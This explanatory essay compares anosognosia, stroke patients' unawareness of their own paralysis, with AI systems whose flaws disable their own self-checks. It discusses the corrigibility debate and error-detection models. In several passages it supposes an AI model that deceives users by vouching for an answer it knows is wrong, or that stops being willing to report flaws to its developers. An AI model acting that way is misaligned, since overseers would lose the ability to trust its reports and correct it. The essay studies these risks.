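# Where the comparison between brain-damaged patients and AI systems with self-concealing flaws breaks down

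## What is a self-concealing flaw, and why compare AI systems with brain-damaged patients?

Some people who lose the use of their left arm after a stroke still say that the arm works. Asked to raise both hands, such a patient raises only the right one and cheerfully explains that the left is tired, or that she has never been ambidextrous. Science History Institute's *The Disappearing Spoon podcast* gives both as typical excuses. Neurologists use the term anosognosia for unawareness of one's own deficit caused by brain damage or disease. This patient has anosognosia for hemiplegia, unawareness of paralysis on one side of the body, which usually follows a stroke in the right half of the brain. The French neurologist Joseph Babinski first described it in 1914. According to StatPearls' *Anosognosia*, an entry in an online medical reference, it affects 10% to 18% of stroke patients with one-sided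 weakness, and some form of unawareness appears in about 81% of people with Alzheimer's dementia, who deny or play down their memory loss.

Some people who work on AI safety fear that AI systems could have a similar fault, one that also disables the system's means of detecting it. Whether studying the patients would help explain such faults depends on what makes the patients unaware of their impairments and whether anything in an AI system works the same way.

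### Not knowing, not admitting and lying

A patient who says "My arm is fine" when it is paralysed may be lying, in denial or anosognosic. A liar knows that the arm is paralysed and has a reason to hide it. A person in denial, in the psychologist's sense, has taken in the bad news but avoids facing it because it hurts. According to StatPearls, such a patient may acknowledge the deficit while minimising its consequences and avoiding treatment. A person with anosognosia does not know that the arm is paralysed. She probably cannot fit the deficit into her picture of herself, and her excuses are confabulation, which means giving a false account without knowing that it is false.

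This is a stubborn kind of not knowing. A driver who has missed a flat tyre learns of it as soon as a passer-by points. Pointing at the arm often settles nothing. General confusion does not explain it either, since a patient may be unaware of one deficit and perfectly aware of another. (Real cases blur, and clinicians themselves sometimes describe anosognosia as an unconscious form of denial.)

When patients are unaware of their symptoms, doctors rely on other sources. Clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke depends on when the symptoms began, and a patient who hasn't noticed them can't say, so the emergency team asks a relative. The US Supreme Court did something similar in 1975. Justice William O. Douglas, disabled by a stroke, slept through hearings and mixed up the facts of important cases but insisted that nothing was wrong with him. According to the Science History Institute, the other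 eight justices secretly agreed to postpone every case that stood at 4–4 so that his vote would not decide any of them. In both examples, someone else has the ground truth, which is the correct answer known independently of what the tested person or system says.

### The same fault in a machine

A self-concealing flaw is one that impairs a system's ability to notice or report it. Anosognosia for hemiplegia fits this definition if the whole brain injury counts as the flaw, because the injury both paralyzes one side of the body and leaves the patient unaware of the paralysis.

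Applying the definition to an AI system requires some terms. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training. They give the model text or tasks and score what it produces, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the scores. Training pressure here means the tendency of training to strengthen whatever scores well, whether or not the designers wanted it. Engineers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. When a user types a question, the program uses the weights to compute a second set of numbers, the activations, which exist only for that input and are used to produce the next word. Researchers can record activations and train a simple classifier on them, called a probe, to detect some property,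 such as whether the model is representing a sentence as true.

Self-report is what a patient or an AI system says about its own state. A model uses the same weights to answer a question and to answer "are you sure?" This is an example of shared-substrate monitoring, which is self-checking that runs on the same tissue, weights or circuits as the function being checked.

Suppose a model translating a contract reverses the meaning of a double negative, and the user asks it to check the translation. The mistake may be a slip, since models pick words partly by chance. In that case, the model rereads the clause, notices the mismatch and corrects it. But if its weights cause it to misread double negatives everywhere, it misreads the original again, finds that it agrees with the translation and reports no error. This flaw is self-concealing, and the report is as sincere as a program's report can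 be. The model is deceptive if it instead reads the clause correctly but writes the wrong translation and vouches for it because doing so serves a goal left by training. The user sees the same report in the last two cases, but the model's activations should differ, because a deceiving model has the correct reading somewhere in them, while a model with the self-concealing flaw may not have it at all.

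Psychologists call the monitoring and judging of one's own mental processes metacognition, and the term is now also applied to computational processes. Whether language models have it is an open question. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and finds no agreed definition and divided results. Some studies report behaviour that resembles reflection on one's own thinking, while others conclude that models' confidence judgments are far from tracking their accuracy. The survey lists several benefits of better metacognition, including the possibility of asking models about their beliefs, goals and thought processes instead of doing complicated analysis of their internals. A self-concealing flaw would make asking unreliable, but only for the questions where the answer matters most.

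### Corrigibility and its basin of attraction

One well-known hope for AI safety relies on the shortcut. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and, in stronger versions, to assist it. *Corrigibility*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, uses a shutdown button as its example. A weakly corrigible system lets people press the button, while a strongly corrigible one would also rebuild it if something destroyed it.

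The optimistic argument about the strong version comes from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's post *Corrigibility* (2017). An agent that designs a successor normally wants it to share the agent's own preferences, so the successor inherits any distortion in them. A corrigible agent wants its successor to share the overseer's preferences. The agent may be somewhat wrong about these, but even a rough picture of the overseer includes the overseer's wish for that picture to improve, so the agent works on improving it. A range of imperfect starting points then leads to the same good end, which mathematicians call a basin of attraction. Christiano compared this to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

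Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST*, relied more on the idea. Under CAST, short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", developers would train a system to have corrigibility as its only goal. An almost-corrigible system should then "assist, rather than resist" the removal of its remaining faults. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, say that to assist, the system should study itself, report its thoughts honestly and "point out ways in which it may have been poorly designed". They call the self-reinforcing effect a hypothesis and propose experiments on it, but report none.

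Christiano gives no formula, but his claim can be put in symbols. Let *d* be the gap between the system's preferences and its overseer's. Inside the basin, every round of revision makes *d* smaller. Split *d* into *v*, the part that the system or its overseers can detect, and *h*, the part that none of them can. Revision reduces *v*. If nothing changes *h*, the gap shrinks towards *h* and stays there, and the process looks like a success to everyone involved. Christiano did not claim otherwise. He set aside how learned corrigibility behaves outside the conditions of training, and granted that it does not adequately protect against failures of reliability.

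So this hope depends on the system noticing the flaw, or at least accepting evidence of it from someone else. A patient with anosognosia does neither. She sees nothing to treat, though she isn't hostile to treatment in any ordinary sense. According to StatPearls, such patients may take less part in rehabilitation and fall more often. Similarly, an AI system could be as willing as Christiano imagines and still be no help in correcting one particular flaw.

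One form of corrigibility would still work even if a system couldn't detect its own flaw. The LessWrong entry describes a system that understands that it is flawed and that its ways of checking itself may be flawed too, and concludes that it should let its programmers correct it even when the correction looks wrong to it. The entry calls building such a system the "hard problem of corrigibility" and lists it as unsolved.

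The sharpest criticism of the basin picture is Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, from December 2025. He and Harms had debated the matter that November in *AI Corrigibility Debate*. Both regard superintelligent AI as an extinction threat, but they disagree about whether CAST would help. Gillen asks the reader to imagine building a cargo ship with only a lake to test it on. The builders can find and fix leaks and drag on the lake, but even after the ship passes every test, they don't know whether it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of rust. To know that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

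For an AI system, the ocean is the period after it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own motives. Engineers call such a change of conditions a distribution shift. Gillen claims that testing and patching will quickly use up the visible problems and then "run out of fuel", because nobody has the theory. He thinks machine learning makes this worse, because the easiest fix for bad behaviour is to train against examples of it, which removes the behaviour whether or not it removes the cause. The system can't help much, because before the shift it can only guess at what the shift will reveal, much as the engineers do. Similarly, a person can follow a habit for years, honestly report no problem with it, and discover only on close examination that she does not endorse it.

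Strictly speaking, many of Gillen's examples are latent flaws, which go unnoticed because there is nothing to notice yet, not because they have damaged anyone's ability to notice them. Others are cases of deception, in which a capable system discovers that it would rather not be corrigible and does not say so. A self-concealing flaw would also be in *h*, and it is worse than a latent flaw in one respect, because the system cannot notice it even after it has begun to do harm.

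The best reply came from a commenter, who asked why there should be no middle ground in which the system has run into a problem, is not yet controlled by it, and tells the developers. Gillen agreed that there can be one, but he thought most of his examples were more abrupt, because someone who sees that a habit works against her usually stops endorsing it at once. The commenter answered that people often take a long time to change a habit they no longer endorse, and that people who lose their religion tend to lose it in stages, with suspicions long before the break. Gillen accepted religion as a decent comparison and fell back on a weaker claim, that there are many messy ways to go from "nothing to report" to "no longer willing to report", and that they are hard to notice, even from the inside.

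Another commenter argued that correction need not run out, because a more capable system does more of it itself, by asking questions, studying what people want and revising its own mistakes. Gillen replied that he worries about flaws a system would examine and keep, since those it corrects on reflection were never the dangerous ones.

The middle ground seems the stronger of the two replies because it replaces a dispute about metaphors with a measurable question: how long is the interval in which the system can detect a flaw and is still disposed to report it? Gillen does not know. His verdict that this path is "near guaranteed to fail" rests on his attempts to imagine flaws that would pass every test, a method he admits could mislead in either direction. He has made a good case that *h* exists but has not shown how big it is. Harms had conceded in November that the basin metaphor hides a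 serious difficulty, since a small change to a mind need not be a small change in how corrigible it is. With a self-concealing flaw, though, there is no such interval and therefore no middle ground, because the flaw and the silence about it begin together, as they do in the patient.

### Who made the comparison, and how to test it

The best-known comparison between these patients and an AI system reverses the roles, with humans as the patients and the AI as the healthy party. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, made it in *The Strangest Thing an AI Could Tell You*, published on LessWrong in 2009. He retold the case of a woman who, when her paralysed arm failed to move, said that it was her daughter's arm and that her daughter had borrowed the wedding ring on its hand. He then asked whether all humans might have some similar damage that makes them explain away an obvious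 fact every time they meet it. The AI he imagined has several checking systems of different designs and cannot rationalise. Of a couple of hundred statements it has made with 99% certainty, only two were wrong. It now reports, with 99.9% certainty, something that human brains are built to deny, and Yudkowsky asked what the craziest thing is that it could say and still be believable.

Yudkowsky wanted his readers to put less trust in what seemed obvious to them. He was not warning about defective machines, and his essay is not evidence that AI systems have anything like anosognosia. Some readers immediately applied the idea to machines, though. One imagined an AI asking its programmer why he had given it a denial mechanism, and the programmer answering that perhaps his own had kept him from seeing it. Another recalled a real C compiler (a program that turns human-readable code into runnable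 code) that inserted a back door into the login program. Whenever it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it put the back-door code into the new copy. Inspecting the source would have revealed nothing, because the malicious code was in the compiler used to rebuild it.

These similarities are suggestive, but an argument from analogy needs more. The argument is that patients and AI systems share some features, patients also have a further property, and so AI systems probably have it too. This reasoning supports its conclusion only if the shared features produce the further property. We therefore need to find what produces the unawareness in patients and then check whether AI systems have it. Similar talk is weak evidence, because a chatbot that claims to have double-checked a sum when it hasn't may sound very like the woman with her daughter's arm, yet may only have learned from human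 writing that such phrases tend to follow sums.

The comparison covers different AI systems depending on which feature of the patients it uses. If the patients are unaware because the damaged tissue also did the monitoring, the comparison covers any model that checks its work with the same weights that produced it. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that the parts of a growing brain learn which other parts are reliable, so the problem arises when a part that has been reliable for a lifetime suddenly starts to produce garbage. If that part had been faulty from birth, he thought, the rest of the brain would have developed checks on it. He offered no evidence for this, and another reader asked for some. If he was right, the comparison covers only AI systems that once monitored themselves well and then lost the ability. According to StatPearls, the exact cause of anosognosia is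 unknown, though it probably involves a disturbance of whatever in the brain makes people aware of their deficits.

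## How does brain damage hide itself from the patient?

Researchers disagree about what the stroke has broken in patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia. It could be the process that checks movements, the connections that carry its results, the ability to revise a belief, or the willingness to face bad news. Only some of these explanations involve shared-substrate monitoring.

### How people know that they have moved

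According to *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, most current theories build on an account of how healthy people control their movements. Suppose a woman decides to raise her left hand.

1. She forms the intention to raise it.
2. Her brain turns the intention into a motor command, a pattern of signals for the muscles.
3. A forward model, which is a process that works out the effects of a movement in advance, predicts how the raised hand will feel.
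4. Her nerves and eyes supply the actual sensations.
5. A comparator, a supposed process that compares the predicted result of an action with the actual result, signals any mismatch.

The brain compares the movement it predicts with the movement the patient's senses register. Small mismatches stay unconscious, and the motor system uses them to fine-tune the movement. When a mismatch exceeds a threshold, it reaches awareness and she notices a failure. If her arm is paralysed and everything else works, the predicted movement is large and her senses register none, so she finds out about the paralysis as soon as she tries to move.

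Damage at different points in this sequence would have different effects. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) traces one possibility to early studies of the condition, which is that the patient may no longer form the intention to move. (The neurologist Kenneth Heilman is a leading proponent of this type of theory, according to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*.) In that case *p* and *s* are both zero, so they agree and nothing alerts her, just as nothing alerts a person who is sitting still. But this theory can't explain the severe cases, in which patients claim to have just clapped their hands.

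There is also evidence that unaware patients do form the intention to move. When people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines start to bulge. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, asked patients with anosognosia to draw lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralysed one. The paralysed hand did not move, but the lines still became ovals, so the brain was still planning the circles and the plan was interfering with the healthy hand. Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, describe the patients as imagining the circles, which is a weaker claim than saying they were trying to draw them. On either reading, the early steps of the sequence still work.

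Another possibility is that *s* never arrives. Many patients have lost feeling on the paralysed side, and many have neglect, a failure to attend to the left side of space. Neither seems to be enough to explain the unawareness. Five of the twelve unaware patients whom Moro and colleagues examined had not lost sensation, while four of the twelve aware patients had. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, points out that patients with neglect still deny the weakness when an examiner holds the paralysed arm up on their right, where they can attend to it.

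That leaves the comparator. If it fails, the patient has a prediction and perhaps also the sensations that contradict it, but no mismatch signal. She therefore relies on the prediction and experiences the movement she planned. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, cite an earlier experiment in which patients had the illusion that their paralysed arm was moving when they planned to move it themselves, but not when they expected someone else to move it. Because the illusion depended on the patient's own plan, it probably came from the prediction.

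### Which damage goes with unawareness?

If there is a comparator, we should be able to locate it by looking at which strokes disable it. Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared Cortical Anatomy for Motor Awareness and Motor Control*, mapped the damage in patients with right-hemisphere strokes who obstinately claimed that they could move their paralysed limbs. The denial was associated with damage to areas that programme movements, particularly premotor areas 6 and 44 and motor area 4, and to the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and the position of the body. The researchers inferred that the brain may monitor a function "within the same cortical network" that carries it out. This is the neurological result that best fits the idea of shared-substrate monitoring.

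This inference goes beyond what the lesions show. A stroke kills the tissue that a blocked artery supplied, regardless of its function. If planning and monitoring were separate systems in neighbouring tissue, a stroke would often destroy both, and the lesion map would look much the same. The inference is also in some tension with the drawing experiment, because the damage has to be severe enough to disable the comparator but mild enough to leave the plan intact. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a review from February 2026, takes the survival of motor planning as a sign that self-monitoring works independently of the systems for action, which is close to the opposite of what Berti's group concluded.

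According to *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, Hans-Otto Karnath's group, also in 2005, emphasised a different location, the posterior insula, which is part of a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain. The insula has no special role in programming movements. *Right insula for our sense of limb ownership and self-awareness of actions* (2010) proposes that the insula is central to the feeling that a limb is one's own and that one is taking part in a movement. If that is correct, the monitor is outside the areas that program movement, and the patient is unaware because her stroke was large enough, or happened to be in the right place, to damage it too.

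Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, cite rates of unawareness of 32% very soon after a right-hemisphere stroke, 18% within the first week and 5% at six months. Studies of patients in their first days therefore include many who will soon recover their awareness, unlike later studies. According to *Error awareness and the insula*, damage to the posterior insula predicts unawareness especially in the first days, while patients who stay unaware have damage in frontal and parietal areas as well.

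Pacella's group also had a much larger sample than earlier studies, with 174 right-hemisphere stroke patients. All had a severely paralysed left arm, and 95 of them were unaware of it. The researchers mapped the dead tissue, but they also estimated which bundles of nerve fibres each stroke had cut. This matters because a region can survive a stroke and still be useless if its connections don't, like a smoke detector with a cut wire to the siren. Unawareness went with damage to three systems or their connections:

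- the premotor loop, which helps to monitor actions
- part of the limbic system, which handles emotion and memory and is active when people think about themselves
- the ventral attention network, which makes important events stand out

No pattern of damage to just one of the three systems, including the one Berti's group had identified, could fully explain the condition. The best-fitting statistical model included both the dead tissue and the cut connections. The data were more than 150 times as probable under this model as under one that used only such things as age, lesion size and the patients' other symptoms. Pacella and colleagues concluded that the condition requires both a failure to monitor movements and a failure to notice what matters and revise beliefs.

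Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, compared 28 patients who were unaware of their motor deficits with 35 who were aware of theirs. They found no region that was more damaged in the unaware group. The groups differed in their damaged connections, and the differences extended well beyond the motor system. But the researchers had traced the unaware patients' lesions by hand from pictures in 21 published papers, often from only one or a few slices of the brain. These lesions were on average about a third of the size of those in the comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that their method underestimates lesion size. I would not expect such data to reliably reveal a region that was more damaged in the unaware group, even if there were one.

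Other researchers have asked whether different kinds of unawareness share a cause. Some people blinded by damage to the visual cortex insist that they can see, a condition called Anton syndrome. In *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, Kletenik, Gaudet and colleagues (2023) studied 267 lesions that had caused blindness or weakness, with or without awareness of the deficit, and worked out which regions each damaged spot is normally connected to. Unawareness of blindness involved a network that included visual areas, while unawareness of weakness involved another that included the insula and the supplementary motor area. Both also involved a network centred on the hippocampus and the precuneus, which are important for memory. Isaiah Kletenik explains in Neuroscience News' *Unmasking Anosognosia* that, in his view, recognising a deficit means comparing what one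 sees now with what one remembers, and updating one's knowledge of what one can do.

That suggests two levels of monitoring, with a specialised check for each ability and a common stage that uses the results. Pini, Bisio and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Visual and Motor Awareness in Human Parietal Cortex*, found the same arrangement but put the common stage in dorsal frontal and parietal regions, which help to control movement and attention. The agreement about two levels is encouraging but less independent than it looks, because all four of these connection studies used data from healthy people's brains to infer what a stroke had disconnected. None of them measured the patients' own connections directly, and Pacella's and Monai's groups used the same software.

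### Admitting the failure and keeping the belief

A common bedside test shows that the comparator account is incomplete. The examiner asks the patient to touch the examiner's hand with her paralysed one, then asks whether she has done it. A patient scores 2 if she denies the paralysis and says she touched the hand, and 1 if she admits she didn't touch it but still denies the paralysis. Doctors count both as anosognosia. A comparator that fails to signal a mismatch between intended and actual movement would explain the first patient, but not the second, who noticed the mismatch and still denies the paralysis.

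Kirsch and colleagues studied this second problem in 26 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, 11 of whom were unaware of their paralysis. Each patient rated from 0 to 10 how well she could do something that takes two hands, such as putting on gloves. After trying it, she rated how well she had done and how well she could do it now. She did this for two different tasks, one with the objects on her left and one with the objects on her right.

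Before trying to put on the gloves, the unaware patients gave themselves much higher ratings than the aware ones did. After trying, most of them admitted that they had failed, about equally whether the gloves were on the left or the right. In the last rating, most patients stayed close to the failure they had just admitted when the gloves were on the right, but most ratings went back up when the gloves were on the left. A patient would in effect agree that she had not put on the gloves and then, moments later, say that she could.

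The researchers described this with a rule from Bayesian statistics, in which a person revises a belief according to how much she trusts the new evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + *w* × (observed result − old estimate)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a patient rates herself 8, then tries the task and rates the attempt 0. If *w* is 1, her new estimate is 0. If *w* is a quarter, it is 6, and she still thinks she can do most of the task. The researchers set *w* either from the patient's confidence in her own ratings or from her score on tests of neglect, with more severe neglect making *w* smaller. On the left, the version based on neglect came closer to the patients' actual answers. Apparently, the patients noticed a failure on the left, but their poor attention to that side kept them from learning much from it.

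The result is neat, but the group was small and the left–right difference only just reached statistical significance. Attention can't fully explain it either, because the aware patients had broadly similar neglect scores. The result does explain why pointing at the arm so often fails to convince the patient, who receives the evidence but gives it too little weight. *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference* adds that a movement is a kind of experiment that tests what one's body is like. A paralysed patient can't carry out this experiment properly, so she has less evidence to begin with, in addition to giving it too little weight.

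### Not wanting to know

Unawareness, which the accounts so far treat as a breakdown, could also be a defence. Babinski noticed that some of his patients had spent years fearing the exact disability they now ignored. Edwin Weinstein and Robert Kahn developed the idea in *Denial of Illness* (1955). They thought that everyone has a motive to deny illness and that anosognosia is an unconscious way of coping with a catastrophe. On this view, the distinction between denial and not knowing mostly disappears, because some part of the patient's mind has to register the illness to keep it out of awareness.

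According to *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Weinstein and Kahn tested this by asking relatives what the patients had been like before the brain damage. The unaware patients had relied on denial more often than the aware ones. This is weak evidence, because relatives who have just watched someone deny a paralysed arm may find it easy to remember other denials.

A standard objection to explaining anosognosia as motivated denial is that people should want to deny a paralysed right arm at least as much as a paralysed left one. Yet *Error awareness and the insula* reports that, across 27 studies, the median rate of anosognosia was 26% after right-hemisphere strokes and 10% after left-hemisphere strokes. The gap may be smaller, because left-hemisphere strokes often damage language and most tests are interviews. Beccherle and colleagues report that when researchers used drawings instead,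 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of unawareness. Gainotti still thinks the asymmetry is partly real, citing studies in which researchers temporarily anaesthetised one hemisphere.

The best experiment on emotion comes from Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2014), in *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*. They gave eight unaware patients and eight aware ones a word task that had nothing to do with their arms. In the easy part, patients completed sentences, and the experimenter praised them. In the hard part, they had to finish each sentence with an unrelated word, and the experimenter told them they were doing badly. Before and after each part, the patients answered seven questions about their ability to move. For some of these, they had to try an action and say whether they had done it.

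After criticism, the unaware patients' answers improved by about 2.5 points out of 7, compared with less than 1 point for the aware patients. Praise did not help. One woman had insisted that she had raised her left arm and clapped. After the criticism, she said that the arm felt weak, and when asked whether she could tie a knot, she replied, "I'm not so sure now". She tried and admitted that she couldn't. Tests one to three days later found no lasting improvement.

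The aware patients had less room to improve, so the comparison between praise and criticism within the unaware group is more informative. Praise always came first in the main experiment, which could have affected the results, but two more patients who received criticism first showed the same pattern. The study is small, but I still find it hard to reconcile with the idea that these patients had lost all ability to monitor themselves. A few minutes of criticism did not repair any brain tissue, so if their awareness improved, enough of that ability must have survived to produce awareness under the right conditions.

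This doesn't show that Weinstein and Kahn were right because, as the researchers point out, the pair's theory could just as easily predict that someone who feels bad will defend herself harder and become less aware. Patients whose awareness improved least tended to have damage to the anterior insula and the putamen, a deep brain structure involved in learning from errors. Besharati and colleagues therefore propose a mixed explanation: the stroke weakens the bodily and emotional signals that normally make people revise their beliefs about themselves, and the patient falls back on her picture of herself from before the stroke. A purely motivational account fits better with a case Gainotti describes, in which a man became aware of his paralysis by watching videos of himself, found this extremely distressing and tried to avoid further sessions.

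### What patients know without saying it

Unawareness can be partial. Four of the twelve patients in the study by Moro and colleagues were fully aware of their other problems, such as poor memory or neglect, and denied only the paralysis. Three were less aware of the paralysis in their arm than in their leg, and for five it was the reverse. Four misjudged what they themselves could do but correctly judged what another paralysed patient, sitting in front of them in a wheelchair, could do. Seven others misjudged both. So some patients understand what paralysis prevents and fail only to apply this to themselves.

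Gainotti takes selective unawareness as a sign that the brain has at least partly separate monitors for different abilities, and that a stroke can disable one of them. This pattern alone doesn't rule out the motivational account, because a person who denies only what she can't bear might also admit to a poor memory and deny a paralysed arm. The differences between arm and leg are harder for that account to explain, because it isn't obvious why one patient would find a paralysed leg unbearable and another a paralysed arm.

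The researchers also tested the same patients for implicit awareness, knowledge that affects what a person does but not what she says. They asked the patients to pick up a large, heavy object. Someone with two good hands holds it at both ends. A patient who is unaware that her left arm is paralysed should therefore put her right hand at the right end and leave the other end for her left hand. A patient who knows, in some sense, that she can't use her left hand should put her right hand nearer the middle, where she can balance the object.

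Five of the twelve patients showed implicit awareness, even though they denied the paralysis when asked. Three showed emergent awareness, in which a patient admits the problem only when she tries to act. The two abilities seemed to depend on different parts of the brain. Patients without implicit awareness tended to have damage to white matter deep in the brain, and those without emergent awareness to the cortex, including the insula. These locations are tentative because there were only twelve patients. But the behaviour itself shows that information about the paralysis can be present in a patient's brain and guide her hand while her self-report stays wrong.

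In the translation example, the only possibilities were that the model misread the clause or that it deceived the user. A patient who reaches for the middle of the object fits neither case. She has the information and uses it, and she is sincere when she says her arm is fine.

### Do the flaw and the monitor share machinery?

In the comparator account as Berti's group developed it, the network that plans movements also checks them. A stroke leaves patients unaware of their paralysis only if it damages planning and checking together. Paralysis alone isn't enough, since most of these studies had a comparison group of patients who were also paralysed and knew it.

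If the crucial damage is in the insula, or in the connections between several networks, the unawareness can be explained without assuming that the brain uses the same machinery to move and to monitor movement. The paralysis and the unawareness are then two injuries with a common cause. The closest match in an AI system would be a separate checker that has failed at the same time as the part it checks, or whose warnings no longer reach the part that writes the answer. The patients who judge other people's paralysis correctly and their own wrongly fit this explanation better than a general loss of the ability to recognise paralysis.

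The belief-updating account separates patients from AI systems differently. The comparator may work, and the patient may even report what it detected, but she doesn't change her beliefs about tomorrow. The relevant question about an AI system would then be whether it takes a mistake it has just admitted into account when it next judges its own abilities. It would matter less that the system uses the same weights for the task and the check. On the motivational account, the monitor doesn't have to be broken. The patient's silence has a purpose, which makes her more like the deceptive model, except that she is deceived as well.

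Beccherle and colleagues report general agreement that anosognosia for hemiplegia results from damage to a complex network and takes several forms, and the evidence supports this view. Some patients claim to have made a movement that never happened, some admit that they failed to move but forget what that implies, and some deny their paralysis but act in ways that take it into account. Berti's hypothesis about the first group offers some support for the argument that a language model will miss its own errors because it checks for them with the same weights that produced them. The other two groups offer little support for it, because their brains have detected the problem.

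## Can a system notice a flaw in the machinery it uses to check itself?

If a check uses exactly the same information as the decision it checks, it can never contradict that decision. *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017) expresses this idea mathematically. It models how people judge their own choices, but the mathematics is not specific to brains.

### When the checker sees only what the decider saw

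Suppose a woman watches dots on a screen and has to say whether they are drifting left or right. Her brain receives a noisy signal, which we can treat as a number that tends to be positive when the dots drift right and negative when they drift left. She answers "right" if the number is above zero. An experimenter then asks how sure she is.

On the simplest account, she judges her confidence from the same number. If it was far above zero, she is confident, and if it was barely above zero, she admits that she was nearly guessing. But she would have answered "left" if the number had been below zero, so her confidence in her answer can never drop below 50%, and she can never report that she got it wrong.

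Yet people do notice that they got it wrong. In simple laboratory tasks, they often signal a mistake right after making it, with no feedback from anyone. Fleming and Daw therefore give the woman two signals. A decision signal drives her answer, and a confidence signal feeds her judgement of that answer. Both depend on the dots, but each has its own noise. Her confidence is then a conditional probability:

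confidence = P(answer is correct | confidence signal, answer given, reliability of both signals)

She would use the same calculation to judge a stranger watching the same screen. If she answers "left" but her confidence signal points firmly to the right, her confidence in that answer falls below 50% and she has detected an error.

This works only if the two signals sometimes disagree. Fleming and Daw use a correlation, *ρ*, to measure how closely the noise in the two signals is linked. When *ρ* is 0, the noise that misled the decision does not affect the confidence signal. When *ρ* is 1 and both signals are equally noisy, the signals are identical and she cannot detect her errors. If she answers correctly 84% of the time and her signals are equally noisy, she detects about 57% of her errors when *ρ* is 0, 34% when it is 0.5, 13% when it is 0.9 and none when it is 1. These detection rates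 are not in the paper, but can be calculated from its equations.

Fleming and Daw suggest that some patients lose insight into their condition because the two signals have become too closely coupled. That would fit Berti's proposal that one cortical network both plans and monitors movements. But they say the cause could also be a noisier confidence signal or the patient's wrong beliefs about how reliable she is. In one of their simulations, the confidence signal is exactly zero, so it favours neither answer, yet the simulated person is still about 70% confident because she knows she is usually right. Similarly, a stroke patient whose arm has worked for sixty years could wrongly conclude that it still works when she gets no useful signal from it.

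The model predicts that people should judge their own performance more accurately after answering than before, because the answer itself carries information about the decision signal. Two experiments in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* confirmed this, although the predicted drop in overall confidence appeared in only one of them. Other evidence suggests that the two signals are partly separate in healthy brains. *The neurological implications of metacognition* reports that magnetic stimulation of the lateral prefrontal cortex makes people worse at judging their performance but not at the task itself.

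The claim about correlation is less secure. Fleming and Daw point out that a rival model of confidence in memory predicts that people judge themselves better, not worse, when the two signals are more closely linked, because confidence then follows performance more tightly. They left it to future experiments to decide between the models. Their assumptions imply that a shared signal prevents error detection, but they have not shown that this explains what happens in patients.

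In a language model, *ρ* depends on the kind of error. In the translated contract example, it is low for a random slip in word choice and close to 1 for the double negatives that the model's weights always cause it to misread.

### Errors that rechecking cannot find

A small calculation shows how much the mix of errors matters. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let a system make errors at rate *e*, and let its checker miss a share *m* of ordinary errors. A share *s* of all errors come from a fault that also blinds the checker, which therefore misses every one of them. The rate of undetected errors is:

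undetected = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

Suppose the system gets one answer in ten wrong and the checker misses one ordinary error in ten, so *e* and *m* are both 0.1. The table shows the percentage of all answers that are wrong and undetected, assuming repeated checks miss ordinary errors independently of one another.

| Share of errors that blind the checker (*s*) | One check | Two checks | Unlimited checks |
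|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.05% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9.01% | 9% |

Repeating the check cannot bring the rate of undetected errors below *e* × *s*, where *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *s* is the share of those errors that the checker can't see. Suppose *e* is 10%, *s* is 0.5, and the checker catches 90% of the errors it can see. An engineer who tested it only on those errors would expect 1% of answers to be wrong and undetected, but the true figure would be 5.5%. A second check would remove less than half a percentage point, and nearly all of the remaining errors would be ones the checker can't see. To go below *e* × *s*, she would have to repair the fault or add a checker that fails on different errors. Another model might do this, depending on how many errors the two models share.

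In practice, a fault can weaken a checker without disabling it completely. For patients, *s* roughly corresponds to the share of paralysis cases in which the patient is unaware of the paralysis. Beccherle and colleagues give estimates of 15% to 54% for right-hemisphere damage, depending on how examiners tested for unawareness. To estimate *s* for a language model, we would need to know whether it misses its errors because it can't recognise them or for some other reason.

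### The same mistake under another name

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. A chat program gives the model one long text, with markers that show which parts the user wrote and which parts the model wrote. Tsui put the same error in either the user's message or the model's reply. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 is, and the error was "The answer is 3". The model replied that the answer was 2 when the error was in the user's message, but when the error was in its own reply, it ended the reply there without correcting it.

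Tsui measured the difference with a score called the blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success rate after its own error ÷ success rate after the user's error)

Success here means reaching the correct answer despite the error. A score of 0 means the model succeeds equally often whether the error is its own or the user's, and a score of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, solved 65.2% of school maths problems when the error was the user's and 1.9% when it was its own, so its blind spot score was 0.97.

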